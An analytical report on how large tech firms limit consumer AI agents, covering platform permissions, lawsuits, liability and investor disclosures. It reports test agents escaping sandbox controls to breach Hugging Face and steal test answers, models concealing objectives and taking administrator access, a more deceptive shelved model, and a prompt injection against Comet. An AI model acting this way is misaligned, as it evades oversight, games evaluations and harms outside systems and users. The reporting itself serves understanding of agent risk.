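Apple allows other companies' agents on the Mac, but it limits them there too. It said in a notice on 2 October 2026 that Full Disk Access would in future require very explicit action by the user. The permission covers stored Mail and Messages content, backups and Safari's browsing history, which macOS otherwise keeps from other apps.

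Full Disk Access was already harder to grant than most permissions. An app can ask for camera access with a pop-up that has a button to allow it, but for Full Disk Access the user has to open the system settings, find the app in a list and switch it on. An app can still walk people through these steps during setup, so they may not realise how much they are sharing.

The security argument is strong here, and it does not depend on anyone acting in bad faith. An agent that has this permission, reads web pages and can send messages has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Apple was right that agents increase the risk, because an agent may follow instructions in an email, while a disk-cleaning program with the same permission runs only fixed code.

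Makers of ordinary Mac utilities object because the permission has always been used mainly by software other than agents. A backup program needs it to copy someone's mail, and antivirus programs, search tools and programs that show what is filling the disk have similar needs. These developers must persuade each new customer to complete the setup, and every extra step or alarming message loses them sales and brings in requests for help. A rule aimed at a few careless agent developers therefore also burdens companies that have used the permission responsibly for years.

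Apple exempts some of its own software from this rule. Time Machine, its backup program, can copy a person's mail without the user granting access in the settings, and Siri AI can search messages because it is part of the system. Terminal, the Mac's command-line program, does need Full Disk Access to open protected files. One can reasonably argue that people who buy a Mac have already decided to trust Apple with its contents, but a rival's assistant still comes with a warning that Siri doesn't carry.

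Apple could take a narrower measure. The Mac already has separate permissions for contacts, calendars and photos. Apple could add one for message history and another for mail, so that an assistant that needed only some files would not receive everything else. It could also make an agent's access expire unless the user renews it. Backup programs would still need the broad permission, but far fewer agents could justify asking for it. Still, this restriction is mild compared with the one in the Siri AI dispute, because rivals can get access if the user allows it. Security is therefore a much better explanation for Apple's conduct here than for its decision to keep Siri AI off European iPhones.

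### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping agent

Amazon sued Perplexity over a shopping agent that Amazon's own customers had chosen to use. The agent, which is part of Perplexity's Comet browser, can sign in to a person's Amazon account, look for a product and buy it. Amazon filed the suit in a federal court in California on 4 November 2025, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main American law against hacking) and a similar state law.

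Amazon alleged that Comet's agent presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, so that Amazon could not tell it from a human shopper. Amazon had asked Perplexity to stop. According to the complaint, when Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025, Perplexity within a day released an update that bypassed it. Amazon said that the agent put customers' accounts at risk and made shopping on its site worse.

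Perplexity answered that the agent works for the customer and should have the same rights. It said that Comet keeps people's Amazon login details on their own devices, and argued that Amazon was protecting its advertising.

The legal dispute is over whether a customer's permission is enough to let an AI agent use their account when the platform objects. A customer can let a friend use their account without the friend becoming a hacker, and Perplexity wants the law to treat software the same way. But in 2016 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against Power Ventures, a company that had entered Facebook accounts with their owners' consent. The court held that this consent was no longer enough once Facebook had told the company to stay out.

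On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction ordering Perplexity to keep its Comet agent out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. She found that Comet had the customers' permission but probably lacked Amazon's. The appeals court temporarily suspended her order later that month. Neither ruling decided the lawsuit. A preliminary injunction applies only while the case continues, and it rests on the judge's estimate of who is likely to win.

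Evidence supports Amazon's security concern. In August 2025 the browser company Brave showed that instructions hidden in a Reddit comment could make Comet's assistant give away a user's email address and a one-time login code. An agent with the same weakness that was signed in to a shop might order things the user did not want, or reveal the user's address and purchases. Shops also have good reason to check whether a person or a program is placing an order, because they detect fraud partly by watching how customers behave.

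Advertising gives Amazon at least as strong a motive. It earned more than $56 billion from ads in 2024, much of it from sellers who pay to appear near the top of search results. If an agent's task is to find the cheapest suitable batteries, whether a listing is sponsored is irrelevant. If many people shopped through agents, sellers would pay less for those positions. Amazon also has its own shopping assistants to promote.

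Amazon does not fully follow the principle it applies to Perplexity, that an agent should identify itself and respect a shop's decision about whether to take part. In 2025 it began testing Buy for Me, an agent that buys goods from other companies' websites for people using Amazon's app. In January 2026 small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking them. Amazon said that they could opt out, which meant it had treated their silence as consent. The two cases are not identical, because Perplexity kept going after Amazon had told it to stop.

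Requiring Comet to identify itself would be a narrower remedy and would address Amazon's complaint about disguise. Amazon could then apply the same fraud checks to every labelled agent and ask the customer to confirm each purchase. But a label also makes an agent easy to block, so Perplexity would have little reason to accept this remedy without some assurance that Amazon would let a well-behaved agent in. Judge Chesney's order was also narrower than a complete ban. It concerned password-protected pages, which left the agent free to compare products on public pages, much as OpenAI's logged-out mode does. That limit fits the security argument fairly well, since most of the harm could happen in customers' accounts.

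### ByteDance's Doubao phone assistant

In China, several companies blocked a phone assistant within days of its release. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released a preview of the assistant on a ZTE phone on 1 December 2025. It was based on Doubao, ByteDance's popular chatbot, and could operate other companies' apps by reading the screen and tapping. A user could ask it to compare a product's price across several shopping apps and add the cheapest option to the basket.

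The assistant could do this because ZTE had built it into the phone's operating system. Android has a permission that lets software simulate taps and swipes, and normally reserves it for the system itself. The other apps' developers had not agreed to this, whereas developers choose which actions to offer Siri AI.

Within a day or two, people using the phone reported that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, was logging them out or warning them about unusual activity. ByteDance switched off the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. Tencent said it had done nothing special and the phone had probably set off existing security checks. Users also ran into obstacles in Alibaba's shopping and payment apps and in some banking apps.

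On 5 December ByteDance restricted the assistant further, stopping it from operating banking and payment apps, collecting the points and rewards that apps offer for regular use, and playing certain games. ByteDance said it wanted to balance the technology's progress against what the industry would accept, and called for clearer rules. It maintained that the assistant acted only with the user's authorisation and handed control back to the user for sensitive steps such as payments.

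Tencent's explanation is plausible. Criminals use software that taps the screen to empty people's accounts, and a bank's app cannot easily distinguish a helpful assistant from malware doing the same thing, so a good security system would respond to automated taps. The trouble also started before anyone could have studied the new phone closely, which fits with checks that were already running.

The commercial motive is equally clear. Tencent and Alibaba compete with ByteDance in AI, and their apps make money from the time people spend in them. An assistant that opens a shopping app, reads one price and leaves would bring in little of that money. It would also let ByteDance decide which shop gets the order.

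Alibaba's later conduct suggests that it did not object to agents in general. In January 2026 it connected its own assistant, Qwen, to its shopping, travel and payment services, so that people could ask Qwen to order and pay for things. Qwen reached these services through connections that Alibaba had built. This is safer than having an agent tap on a screen, because each service can identify the agent's requests and limit what it does. Alibaba could offer Doubao the same kind of connection and require the same confirmations before payment, which would leave it little security reason to refuse the assistant.

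Some of ByteDance's own restrictions matched a specific danger more closely than others. Keeping the agent out of banking apps was a broad limit, because it prevented the agent from checking a balance as well as moving money, but mistakes there are expensive and the banks had not agreed to take part. The limits on games and reward points mainly protected other players from automated competition, and companies from paying a machine rewards meant for human attention, rather than protecting the phone's owner.

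## Liability, reputation and the effect of incidents

ByteDance kept its phone assistant out of banking apps, where mistakes are expensive. When an agent makes a mistake, it is often unclear who would have to pay. A company that sells an agent may face claims from its users, from banks and from people who have never used the product. It could also lose customers and investors. The volunteers behind a free program like OpenClaw have much less at stake, which could help explain why large firms restrict their agents more. The legal risk is real, though courts have barely begun to define it. So far, there is little sign that incidents have driven many customers away.

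### Who pays for a purchase the user did not want

American law limits how much consumers can lose to payments they did not authorise. Credit card holders lose at most $50, but debit card holders can lose more if they are slow to report the problem. With debit cards and bank transfers, customers who give another person their card or login are responsible for everything that person spends, even if it is more than they agreed to, until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's payments.

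An AI agent with a saved card is in a similar position, but the rule dates from 1978 and refers to a "person". Suppose a user asks an agent to find a cheap kettle. If the agent proposes a bad one and the user approves the purchase, the payment is almost certainly authorised, and the user can only try to return the kettle. If the user asked only for a comparison and the agent bought a kettle anyway, the bank could argue that the user had given the agent access to the card. The user could reply that software is not a person and that nobody gave it permission to buy anything.

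The user has the best case for a refund if a prompt injection caused the purchase, because the attacker never had permission to spend the money. But the bank would see a valid payment made through access the user had set up. European law also requires banks to refund most unauthorised payments, but whether the user consented is just as open to dispute. No court appears to have ruled on who bears the loss in such a case.

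Confirmation steps leave a record that the user approved the payment, which protects the company as well as the customer in these disputes. But people tend to approve such requests without much thought, so a court that relied on these records could hold them to terms they had barely read.

Payment rules mainly divide losses among the customer, the bank and the shop. The agent's developer usually pays only if one of them sues it successfully or the developer has promised to cover the loss. A developer may therefore have less financial reason to prevent bad purchases than the size of the losses would suggest.

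### When an agent agrees to something

Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. The act allows two computer programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. This works well for a program that reorders printer paper when stocks run low, but it is harder to apply to a language model that offers a discount its owner had told it never to give.

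The best-known related ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The case concerned misleading information rather than a contract made by an agent, and other courts do not have to follow it.

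People who sell things through an agent face the same uncertainty. In October 2026 the Associated Press reported that Meta's Muse had given a user's home address to a buyer and arranged a pickup without the user's knowledge, according to EconoTimes' *Apple Warns AI Agents Could Exceed Permissions and Trigger Hard-to-Reverse Actions* (2026). Meta linked the disclosure to permissions the user had granted when connecting his Marketplace profile. If a buyer in such a case insisted on the purchase, the seller would have to explain why Muse could answer buyers but not agree to a sale.

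Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Anthropic was unsure when, or whether, an agent's action legally binds the person or organisation that deployed it. Anthropic expressed this uncertainty in its share prospectus, the document a company publishes before it first sells shares to the public. No court appears to have settled the question for agents built on language models.

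### Claims against the developer

The lawsuits Anthropic expects, according to the same prospectus, include claims for defective products, negligence, failure to warn and breaches of consumer protection law (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*). Anthropic also told investors that it was unclear whether the law would treat an AI system as a product or a service. The distinction matters because an American manufacturer can often be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Someone suing over a service usually has to prove carelessness, which would be difficult against a company that had tested its agent thoroughly.

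AI companies try to limit these claims by contract. ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' terms of use, reads Claude's consumer terms as making users responsible for the consequences of the agent's actions. It also reports that Anthropic's terms cap the company's liability to developers who build on its models at $100 or 12 months' fees. Under the 12-month cap, a small business that paid $50 a month could recover no more than $600, even if the agent destroyed records worth far more.

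Anthropic warned investors that these caps might not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims over autonomous agents. The caps also don't apply to outsiders, who never agreed to the terms. A user's friend could sue if an agent leaked their private messages, and a company could sue if an agent broke into its systems. Amazon, for example, sued Perplexity over an agent that Amazon's own customers had chosen to use.

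In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own. He suggested that the developers or users who instruct them would be liable, but he also asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible for a result nobody expected. In October the FTC sent Anthropic a compulsory request for information about consumer protection, privacy and product safety. The request is not a finding that the company broke the law.

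Insurance may not protect companies from the largest losses. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong purchase or a deleted folder, are far smaller, but a flaw in a popular agent could cause many of them at once. An error that cost 100,000 users $200 each would total $20 million.

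### The new European rules and the exemption for free software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive resolves some of this uncertainty. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product, including AI systems and cloud-based programs. A developer can be liable for a defect without having been careless, and the developer's terms of use cannot exclude that liability. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one once the claimant shows that it is likely.

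However, the directive only lets people claim for injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that they do not use for work. They cannot claim for a purely financial loss or for a breach of privacy alone. If a faulty agent deleted someone's family photographs, the developer might have to pay to restore them. But the victim would usually have to rely on other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules, if a hostile email made the agent forward tax documents or buy a television. The directive is therefore better suited to accidents than to the thefts that the lethal trifecta makes possible.

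The directive also excludes free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. OpenClaw is free and belongs to a non-profit foundation, so its volunteers can probably rely on this exclusion, though no court has tested it for an agent. A company that builds OpenClaw into a product it sells is liable for defects in the whole product, including the free parts.

Charging nothing does not by itself exempt large firms from the directive. Supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as a commercial activity if the company uses the data for anything beyond purposes such as keeping the software secure. Muse would probably meet that test if Meta released it in Europe on its American terms, which let the company train models on people's interactions unless they opt out.

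The new rules do not seem to have deterred OpenAI, which brought its dots to European consumers on 2 December, a week before the directive starts to apply. Launching early may not offer much protection, because a substantially modified product can count as a new one under the directive, and companies update their agents constantly.

Outside Europe, OpenClaw's developers rely mainly on their licence, which offers the program "as is" and disclaims liability. The disclaimer does not bind third parties, such as the developer whose reputation an OpenClaw agent attacked. But anyone who sued would first have to work out which of hundreds of contributors was at fault, and few of them could pay much. The project also has no subscribers who can cancel and no share price to fall. The attention was hard on Steinberger, but the project kept releasing new versions.

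### What companies tell investors about agents

US securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to describe the main risks to their business. Apple, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Anthropic all listed AI agents among these risks in their latest filings.

| | Apple's annual filing, 3 November 2026 | Alphabet's recent filing | Anthropic's prospectus, 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
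| What agents might do | Exceed their permissions, defy directions and conceal their actions | Act outside their intended scope | Cause harm "independently and at scale" without human intervention |
| Incidents of the company's own | None involving an Apple agent | Unexpected behaviour by agents during testing | Models gained access to real computer systems during security tests |
| Possible consequences | Legal liability, regulatory action, damage to reputation and competitive position | "Severe or catastrophic" security and societal incidents | Legal claims, regulatory action, damage to reputation and, at worst, a threat to humanity |

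Apple's warning covers other companies' agents as well as its own, and Apple said it might have limited ability to supervise outside tools. This is consistent with its decision to tighten Full Disk Access. But EconoTimes' *Apple Lists Legal Liability Among AI Risks* (2026) notes that the filing lists legal liability separately from agents' unauthorised actions and does not connect the two. The filing is therefore poor evidence that Apple limits Siri's abilities for fear of lawsuits.

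Warnings like these protect the company that publishes them. Listed companies that include meaningful warnings with their forecasts get some protection from investors' suits if the forecasts prove wrong. This protection does not cover a company's first public sale of shares, and investors can sue over important facts missing from the prospectus. Anthropic therefore had good reason to list every danger its lawyers could identify.

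Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's 335-page IPO filing, compared with 38 in the filing by SpaceX, which also develops AI. A chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, shows 69,800 words of risks for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta. It also shows 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum, so a long list of risks does not by itself indicate a dangerous product. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

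A statement about something that has already happened is better evidence than a warning about what could happen. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to pursue a claim that Alphabet had misled them by leaving its risk warnings unchanged after it discovered a privacy flaw in Google+, its former social network. Alphabet later settled the case for $350 million. The case may be one reason Alphabet described behaviour it has observed in tests in its recent filing.

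Some of Anthropic's admissions are also too specific and unflattering to dismiss as routine legal language. It told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result. Four models reached real computer systems during cybersecurity testing sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One used a stored password to take administrator control of another organisation's system and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models tried to evade human oversight.

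But a prospectus is also meant to attract investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company. He may be right despite the length of the warnings, since lawyers can write many pages about a risk without saying how likely it is.

The filings show that the companies knew about the risks, and a customer who later sued could use the warning to argue that the company had foreseen the harm. However, the filings do not prove that a company withheld a particular feature because of those risks. All three companies continued to expand their agents during the months around their filings.

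### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model could exploit security flaws, and had disabled some safeguards to see their full abilities. The models, working as agents, got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

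Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the goal of the attack was to cheat on a test by stealing the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the agents were its own.

The breach did not involve a consumer product, and nobody had planted instructions for the models to follow. It was more like the accidents in which an agent deletes files, though far more serious. OpenAI said afterwards that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. That is the company's own judgement, but safeguards were switched off for the test, so the incident is limited evidence about the agents that customers use.

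Before the breach, agents in the test environment had found unexpected ways to communicate with one another in May and caused an outage in early July, according to OpenAI's report. After the breach, OpenAI paused some model development for two weeks, according to Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards*. The pause included training related to GPT-6 Astra, the company's next major model, although Astra was not involved in the breach. OpenAI used the time to strengthen the isolation and monitoring of its models.

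OpenAI also slowed Astra's release. Some cybersecurity customers received it first and other paying customers later, but users on the free tier and the cheapest plan did not get it. A small group of testers got the most advanced cybersecurity functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* describes a new safeguard that can slow, pause or stop a task if the agent appears to be doing something unauthorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may have to review the action, while in software that outside developers build on the model, the task stops.

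OpenAI warned that this safeguard would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. The company accepted a less reliable product for a chance to stop an agent before it did serious damage. This is good evidence of a security motive, because false alarms annoy paying customers and bring in no revenue.

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

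### Holding back a model does not hold back a feature

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was costly, but it did not withdraw any agent feature. A feature gives an agent access to something, such as a mailbox or a payment card, while the model affects how capable the agent is and how reliably it follows instructions. If a company cancels a model, its agents can keep all their existing access and run on an older model.

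That autumn, OpenAI introduced dots a day after Reuters reported the shelving, and by December it had let its agents control users' Chrome tabs and spend money. OpenAI had become more cautious about which models it released, but there is little sign that the summer's incidents made it slower to expand what its agents could do.

This combination could be reasonable. A model that stays within its instructions makes every feature safer, and OpenAI kept approval steps for purchases. But good alignment results do not rule out prompt injection, so they do not show that an agent is safe to connect to a mailbox. A company could also do the opposite and release a powerful new model without giving it access to users' accounts.

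Anthropic's decisions followed a similar pattern. It delayed the first stage of training its next major model for more than a month while it improved protection against theft of the model. It also suspended some cybersecurity tests after its own models reached outside systems. The company told investors that the training pause could delay revenue and help competitors. But the pause addressed model theft, which is a different risk from a hostile email taking over a customer's agent. In late August Anthropic opened its Chrome extension to every paying subscriber.

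### Whether incidents cost companies customers

If reputational damage restrains large firms, they should lose users or sales after serious incidents, or their managers should at least expect to. Microsoft's reversal on Recall is the clearest case of bad publicity changing a consumer feature. The 2026 incidents provide much weaker evidence.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. This was slow by the company's standards, and Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled compared with OpenAI. He attributes the slowdown mainly to the quality of Anthropic's models relative to competitors', including OpenAI's Astra, but also mentions customers' concerns about data retention and a possible seasonal dip. So OpenAI gained on Anthropic in the same quarter as the Hugging Face breach. Both companies had incidents that summer, so the comparison cannot isolate the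 effect of either company's, but it suggests that customers cared more about how well the models worked than about the incidents.

Share prices are little help in measuring the effect of incidents on these firms. OpenAI is not publicly traded. Apple's shares fell by about 2% on the day it published its warning about agents, but Herrera attributes the fall to the cost of memory chips and slower growth in Apple's services business. Apple had also reported no incident involving its own agents.

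Hugging Face's response may have limited the damage to OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw "no malicious intent" (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*), and the two companies worked together on the aftermath. Ordinary ChatGPT users had lost nothing. An incident in which thousands of people lost money or private messages would be a much better test of whether customers leave.

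A manager can estimate the sales lost by enforcing a rule much more easily than the customers kept by avoiding a scandal. Herrera reports that Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found had violated its usage policies. If the same share applied to the third quarter, that would be between $840 million and $1.18 billion. The estimate covers violations of every kind, so it does not measure harm by agents.

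Managers may also be cautious because they expect a loss that has not yet happened. Apple has more reason to worry than most because it has spent years selling its products on privacy. It warns in its filing that agents' need for personal data could weaken customers' confidence in its protections. Anthropic warned that a serious incident could affect it even if another company's model was responsible. Any company that relies on its reputation faces this problem, since it can pay for careful testing and still suffer from a rival's mistake.

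Meta is the best counterexample to the idea that a poor reputation for privacy keeps a firm from releasing an agent. Its privacy record was poor long before it built one, and included a $5 billion penalty from the FTC in 2019, yet it launched Muse, which attracted 500,000 users in its first week. Its reputation may still have influenced the design, since Meta built extensive safeguards and advertised them. Meta may also have less to lose than Apple from a privacy scandal, because many people already distrust it.

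The early success of Muse does not prove that reputation is unimportant to users. Half a million people is a small fraction of the Americans who use Facebook and Instagram, and the most distrustful probably never installed the app. The figure also dates from before the Associated Press reported that Muse had given away a user's address. Data on how many people kept using Muse after that report would be better evidence, but Meta has not published any.

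## Does the caution of large firms slow risky deployment overall?

Despite its poor reputation for privacy, Meta released a personal agent, Muse, so Americans who wanted one no longer had to wait for a more cautious company. When one firm withholds a feature, some customers do without it and others switch to a substitute that may be more dangerous. Whether caution reduces harm overall depends on how many people switch and how much riskier the substitute is.

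### Comparing the harm of releasing and withholding

Four quantities determine the result when a large firm withholds an agent feature:

- **N** is the number of people denied the feature who would otherwise have used it.
- **h** is the yearly harm per user if the firm had released it, counted in serious incidents such as the theft of a document.
- **k** is the yearly harm per user of a riskier substitute, such as OpenClaw.
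- **d** is displacement, the share of those N people who use the riskier substitute instead.

Releasing the feature would cause Nh incidents a year. If the firm withholds it, dN people use the substitute and have dNk incidents between them. The difference is the harm that withholding avoids:

Harm avoided per year = N(h − dk)

This is positive only when d is below h/k. The number of people affects the size of the result but not whether withholding helps.

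Whether withholding a feature reduces incidents depends heavily on how many people turn to a riskier substitute. As an invented example, suppose the feature would have 100 million users (N) and cause 1 incident a year per 1,000 users (h), while the substitute causes 20 per 1,000 (k). Withholding the feature then reduces incidents only if fewer than 5% (h/k) of those users turn to the substitute. At 1%, withholding prevents 80,000 incidents a year, while at 10% it adds 100,000.

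Displacement should include only people who use the substitute because the firm withheld its own product. A programmer who would have run OpenClaw anyway faces the same risk whether or not the firm releases its product.

Nobody has measured h or k among real users. The nearest evidence is a test by Wajo, which makes a personal assistant called Fo. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) tested Fo and OpenClaw in the same simulated world, where shops, landlords and friends answer email. Some tasks contained traps. For example, a user might say "see what Dana thinks" about a draft without having approved sending it, and the agent failed if it emailed Dana without asking.

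OpenClaw, as installed, did something the user had not agreed to in 46 of 174 trap runs (26%), compared with 10 of 172 (6%) for Fo. Both passed about 91% of the time on matching tasks where the agent should have gone ahead, so Fo did not get its lower rate by refusing to act.

If real incidents occurred in the same proportion, h/k would be about 0.22, and withholding would reduce harm as long as fewer than 22% of people switched to OpenClaw. But Wajo was testing its own product, which had more tools than OpenClaw. Most of the traps concerned unapproved messages and private details, and none covered malicious skills or control panels open to the internet. Including those would make OpenClaw look worse and lower the threshold, possibly to well below 22%.

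### What the formula leaves out

Delaying a product by a year makes later years safer only if the product improves in the meantime. If the improvement would have come anyway, for example from models that better resist prompt injection, the delay spares users the most dangerous year. But if it depends on seeing how attackers target real users, the delay postpones the improvement as well. Both kinds of improvement have happened, since newer models do much better in tests and Anthropic trains Claude partly on attacks it sees in use.

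The formula also leaves out the benefit people lose when a firm withholds an agent. Suppose a serious incident costs its victim $500 on average. At the invented rate of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 50 cents per user per year, and an agent that saved someone a single hour would be worth far more than that. On those numbers, withholding the agent would leave users worse off on average even if nobody switched to OpenClaw. The comparison is less clear when the harm falls on other people, such as a friend whose messages leak, because they get none of the benefit.

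An average rate of harm also doesn't show the risk that one attack will hit many people at once. If an agent had 100 million users and an attacker found a way to take it over for 1 in 100 of them, a million people could be affected, ten times the yearly total in the example. OpenClaw's users are also exposed to common flaws, but OpenClaw has far fewer users, and they run it with different models and settings. A large firm, however, can fix a flaw on its servers for everyone at once.

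A large firm's release could also attract people who already use a riskier product, including people who were never the firm's customers. In the invented example, 1,000 people moving from OpenClaw to the safer product would prevent an expected 19 incidents a year.

There is little sign yet that this has happened on a large scale. OpenClaw's downloads began to fall before Google announced Spark, and cost and unstable updates explain the decline better than competition from the large firms does.

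One company's agent release can increase the use of less restricted agents. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* reports that excitement over Anthropic's Cowork in January drew more users to OpenClaw. People who heard what an agent could do apparently went looking for one with fewer limits.

### How long the firms waited

OpenClaw quickly became popular in late January 2026 after a post on the technology forum Hacker News, according to *Agents Unleashed*. The table measures the time from 30 January, when OpenClaw got its present name, to each company's first personal agent that could keep working on people's accounts in the background. The Microsoft and Anthropic entries are based on *Gemini Spark*, which lists their products as competitors to Google's.

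| Company | First comparable release | Months after 30 January 2026 | Other developments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Spark, late May, for US subscribers to its most expensive plan | 4 | Free in some places by 18 November |
| Meta | Muse, 8 September, free in the US | 7 | Not yet in Europe on 3 December |
| Microsoft | Autopilot, 25 September | 8 | Copilot Actions, its Windows agent, apparently not fully released in October |
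| OpenAI | Dots, 29 September, for subscribers to expensive plans | 8 | On the $20 plan worldwide from 2 December |
| Anthropic | Claude Duet, 21 October | 9 | Dispatch, which starts desktop tasks from a phone, released in March |
| Apple | None by early December | More than 10 so far | Reportedly hopes to release one before the end of 2027 |

Amazon's Buy for Me only handles shopping, so it is not comparable. ByteDance released its phone assistant in December 2025, before most people had heard of OpenClaw.

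Five of the six companies released something within nine months, but these first releases reached far fewer people than the companies' usual audiences. Google took almost ten months to offer its agent free, a change Bonggolto (2026) reports in *Google just made its best Gemini agent free*. OpenAI still charges for dots, so people who will not pay $20 a month are still waiting. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) quotes Altman telling reporters to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday".

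Apple could wait almost two years to release an AI agent. Lange (2026), in *Bloomberg's Mark Gurman Says Apple Is a Year Behind on AI Agents*, quotes Gurman as saying that Apple is working on one and hopes to release it before the end of 2027. Apple plans smaller steps first. *Apple може відстати від конкурентів на ринку ШІ через повільний розвиток Siri* (InternetUA, 2026) relays Gurman's forecast that from December Siri should be able to chain several actions in Apple's own apps, such as finding a photo, cropping it and emailing it. Support for other companies' apps would follow in 2027.

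Caution does not explain all of this time. 凤凰网's *美媒：苹果开发周期约12个月，AI智能体竞争面临落后风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, says that Apple settles most features of a new operating system about 12 months before it ships. Apple would therefore have largely fixed its plans for autumn 2026 before OpenClaw existed. If it had decided in February 2026 to build a similar agent, its normal schedule would have put the release in autumn 2027 even without security concerns.

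### How many people use each kind of agent

Estimates of the number of users come from different sources and count different things, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Product | Estimated users | Period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | At most a few hundred thousand | At its height in 2026 |
| Perplexity's Comet | 2.8 million a week | Peak before late March 2026 |
| ChatGPT's browser agent | Under 1 million a week | Early 2026 |
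| Muse | More than 4 million a week, over 3 million of whom give it prompts | About three weeks after launch |
| ChatGPT, for any purpose | Almost 1 billion a week | 2026 |

The OpenClaw row is a guess, because downloads exaggerate its use. In late February, Openclaw Newsletter reported 1.2 million weekly downloads through npm, but only 3,284 installations in 30 days through Homebrew, another way to install it on a Mac. The Homebrew figure isn't a count of users either, because it leaves out people who installed OpenClaw in other ways. Similarweb ranks OpenClaw's Android companion app 2,833rd among tools apps in the United States, which suggests little use by the general public, although people can reach their agent through WhatsApp instead. *Agents Unleashed* refers to millions of installations within days, but the project's downloads and security firms' scans give little support for that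 many separate users.

Tech Brew's *The race to create the new, safer OpenClaw* gives the figures for Comet and ChatGPT's browser agent and calls consumer agents "largely a dud so far". Muse did better, passing 3 million weekly users according to Meta's internal data, reported in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports more than 5 million downloads by 1 October. The ChatGPT total comes from The Information's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target*. No comparable public figures are available for Spark or dots.

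These numbers allow a rough estimate of displacement. Suppose 300,000 people used OpenClaw, all because large firms offered nothing similar. If 100 million people would have used a large firm's agent in early 2026, displacement was 0.3%, far too low to cancel the benefit of waiting. But 100 million may be much too high. If only 4 million would have used one, as many as used Muse each week soon after its launch, displacement was 7.5%, which is above the invented 5% threshold but well below the 22% that Wajo's test suggests.

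The 7.5% probably overstates displacement. Muse was available in only one country and had been out for less than a month, so worldwide demand was presumably higher than 4 million. Many OpenClaw users were programmers who wanted an agent they could change, so a more restricted product would not have satisfied them. On this evidence, the large firms' caution probably avoided more harm than it caused in the first half of 2026, although the amount avoided may have been modest because few people were ready to use an agent.

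### How many people would grant broad access

Someone who installs an agent but never connects their mailbox or bank card has much less to lose, so the calculation also depends on how many people grant broad access. Surveys give only indirect evidence about that.

*US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a survey of 2,026 American adults by SEON, a fraud-prevention company. Half were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card details, even for a purchase they had requested. The share was 34% among Millennials and 65% among Boomers. *Most Americans are OK with AI managing their money* (Randall, 2026) reports on a survey by the financial technology company FIS, in which most people were comfortable with AI watching over their money but not spending it.

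The SEON survey also found that 68% of adults used an AI agent at least once a week for a personal task. That would be roughly 180 million Americans, about 45 times as many as used Muse in a week. Many respondents must have been counting chatbots or other assistants that do not act on their own. The question about credit cards is less ambiguous, but it still measures how people feel about something many of them have never tried.

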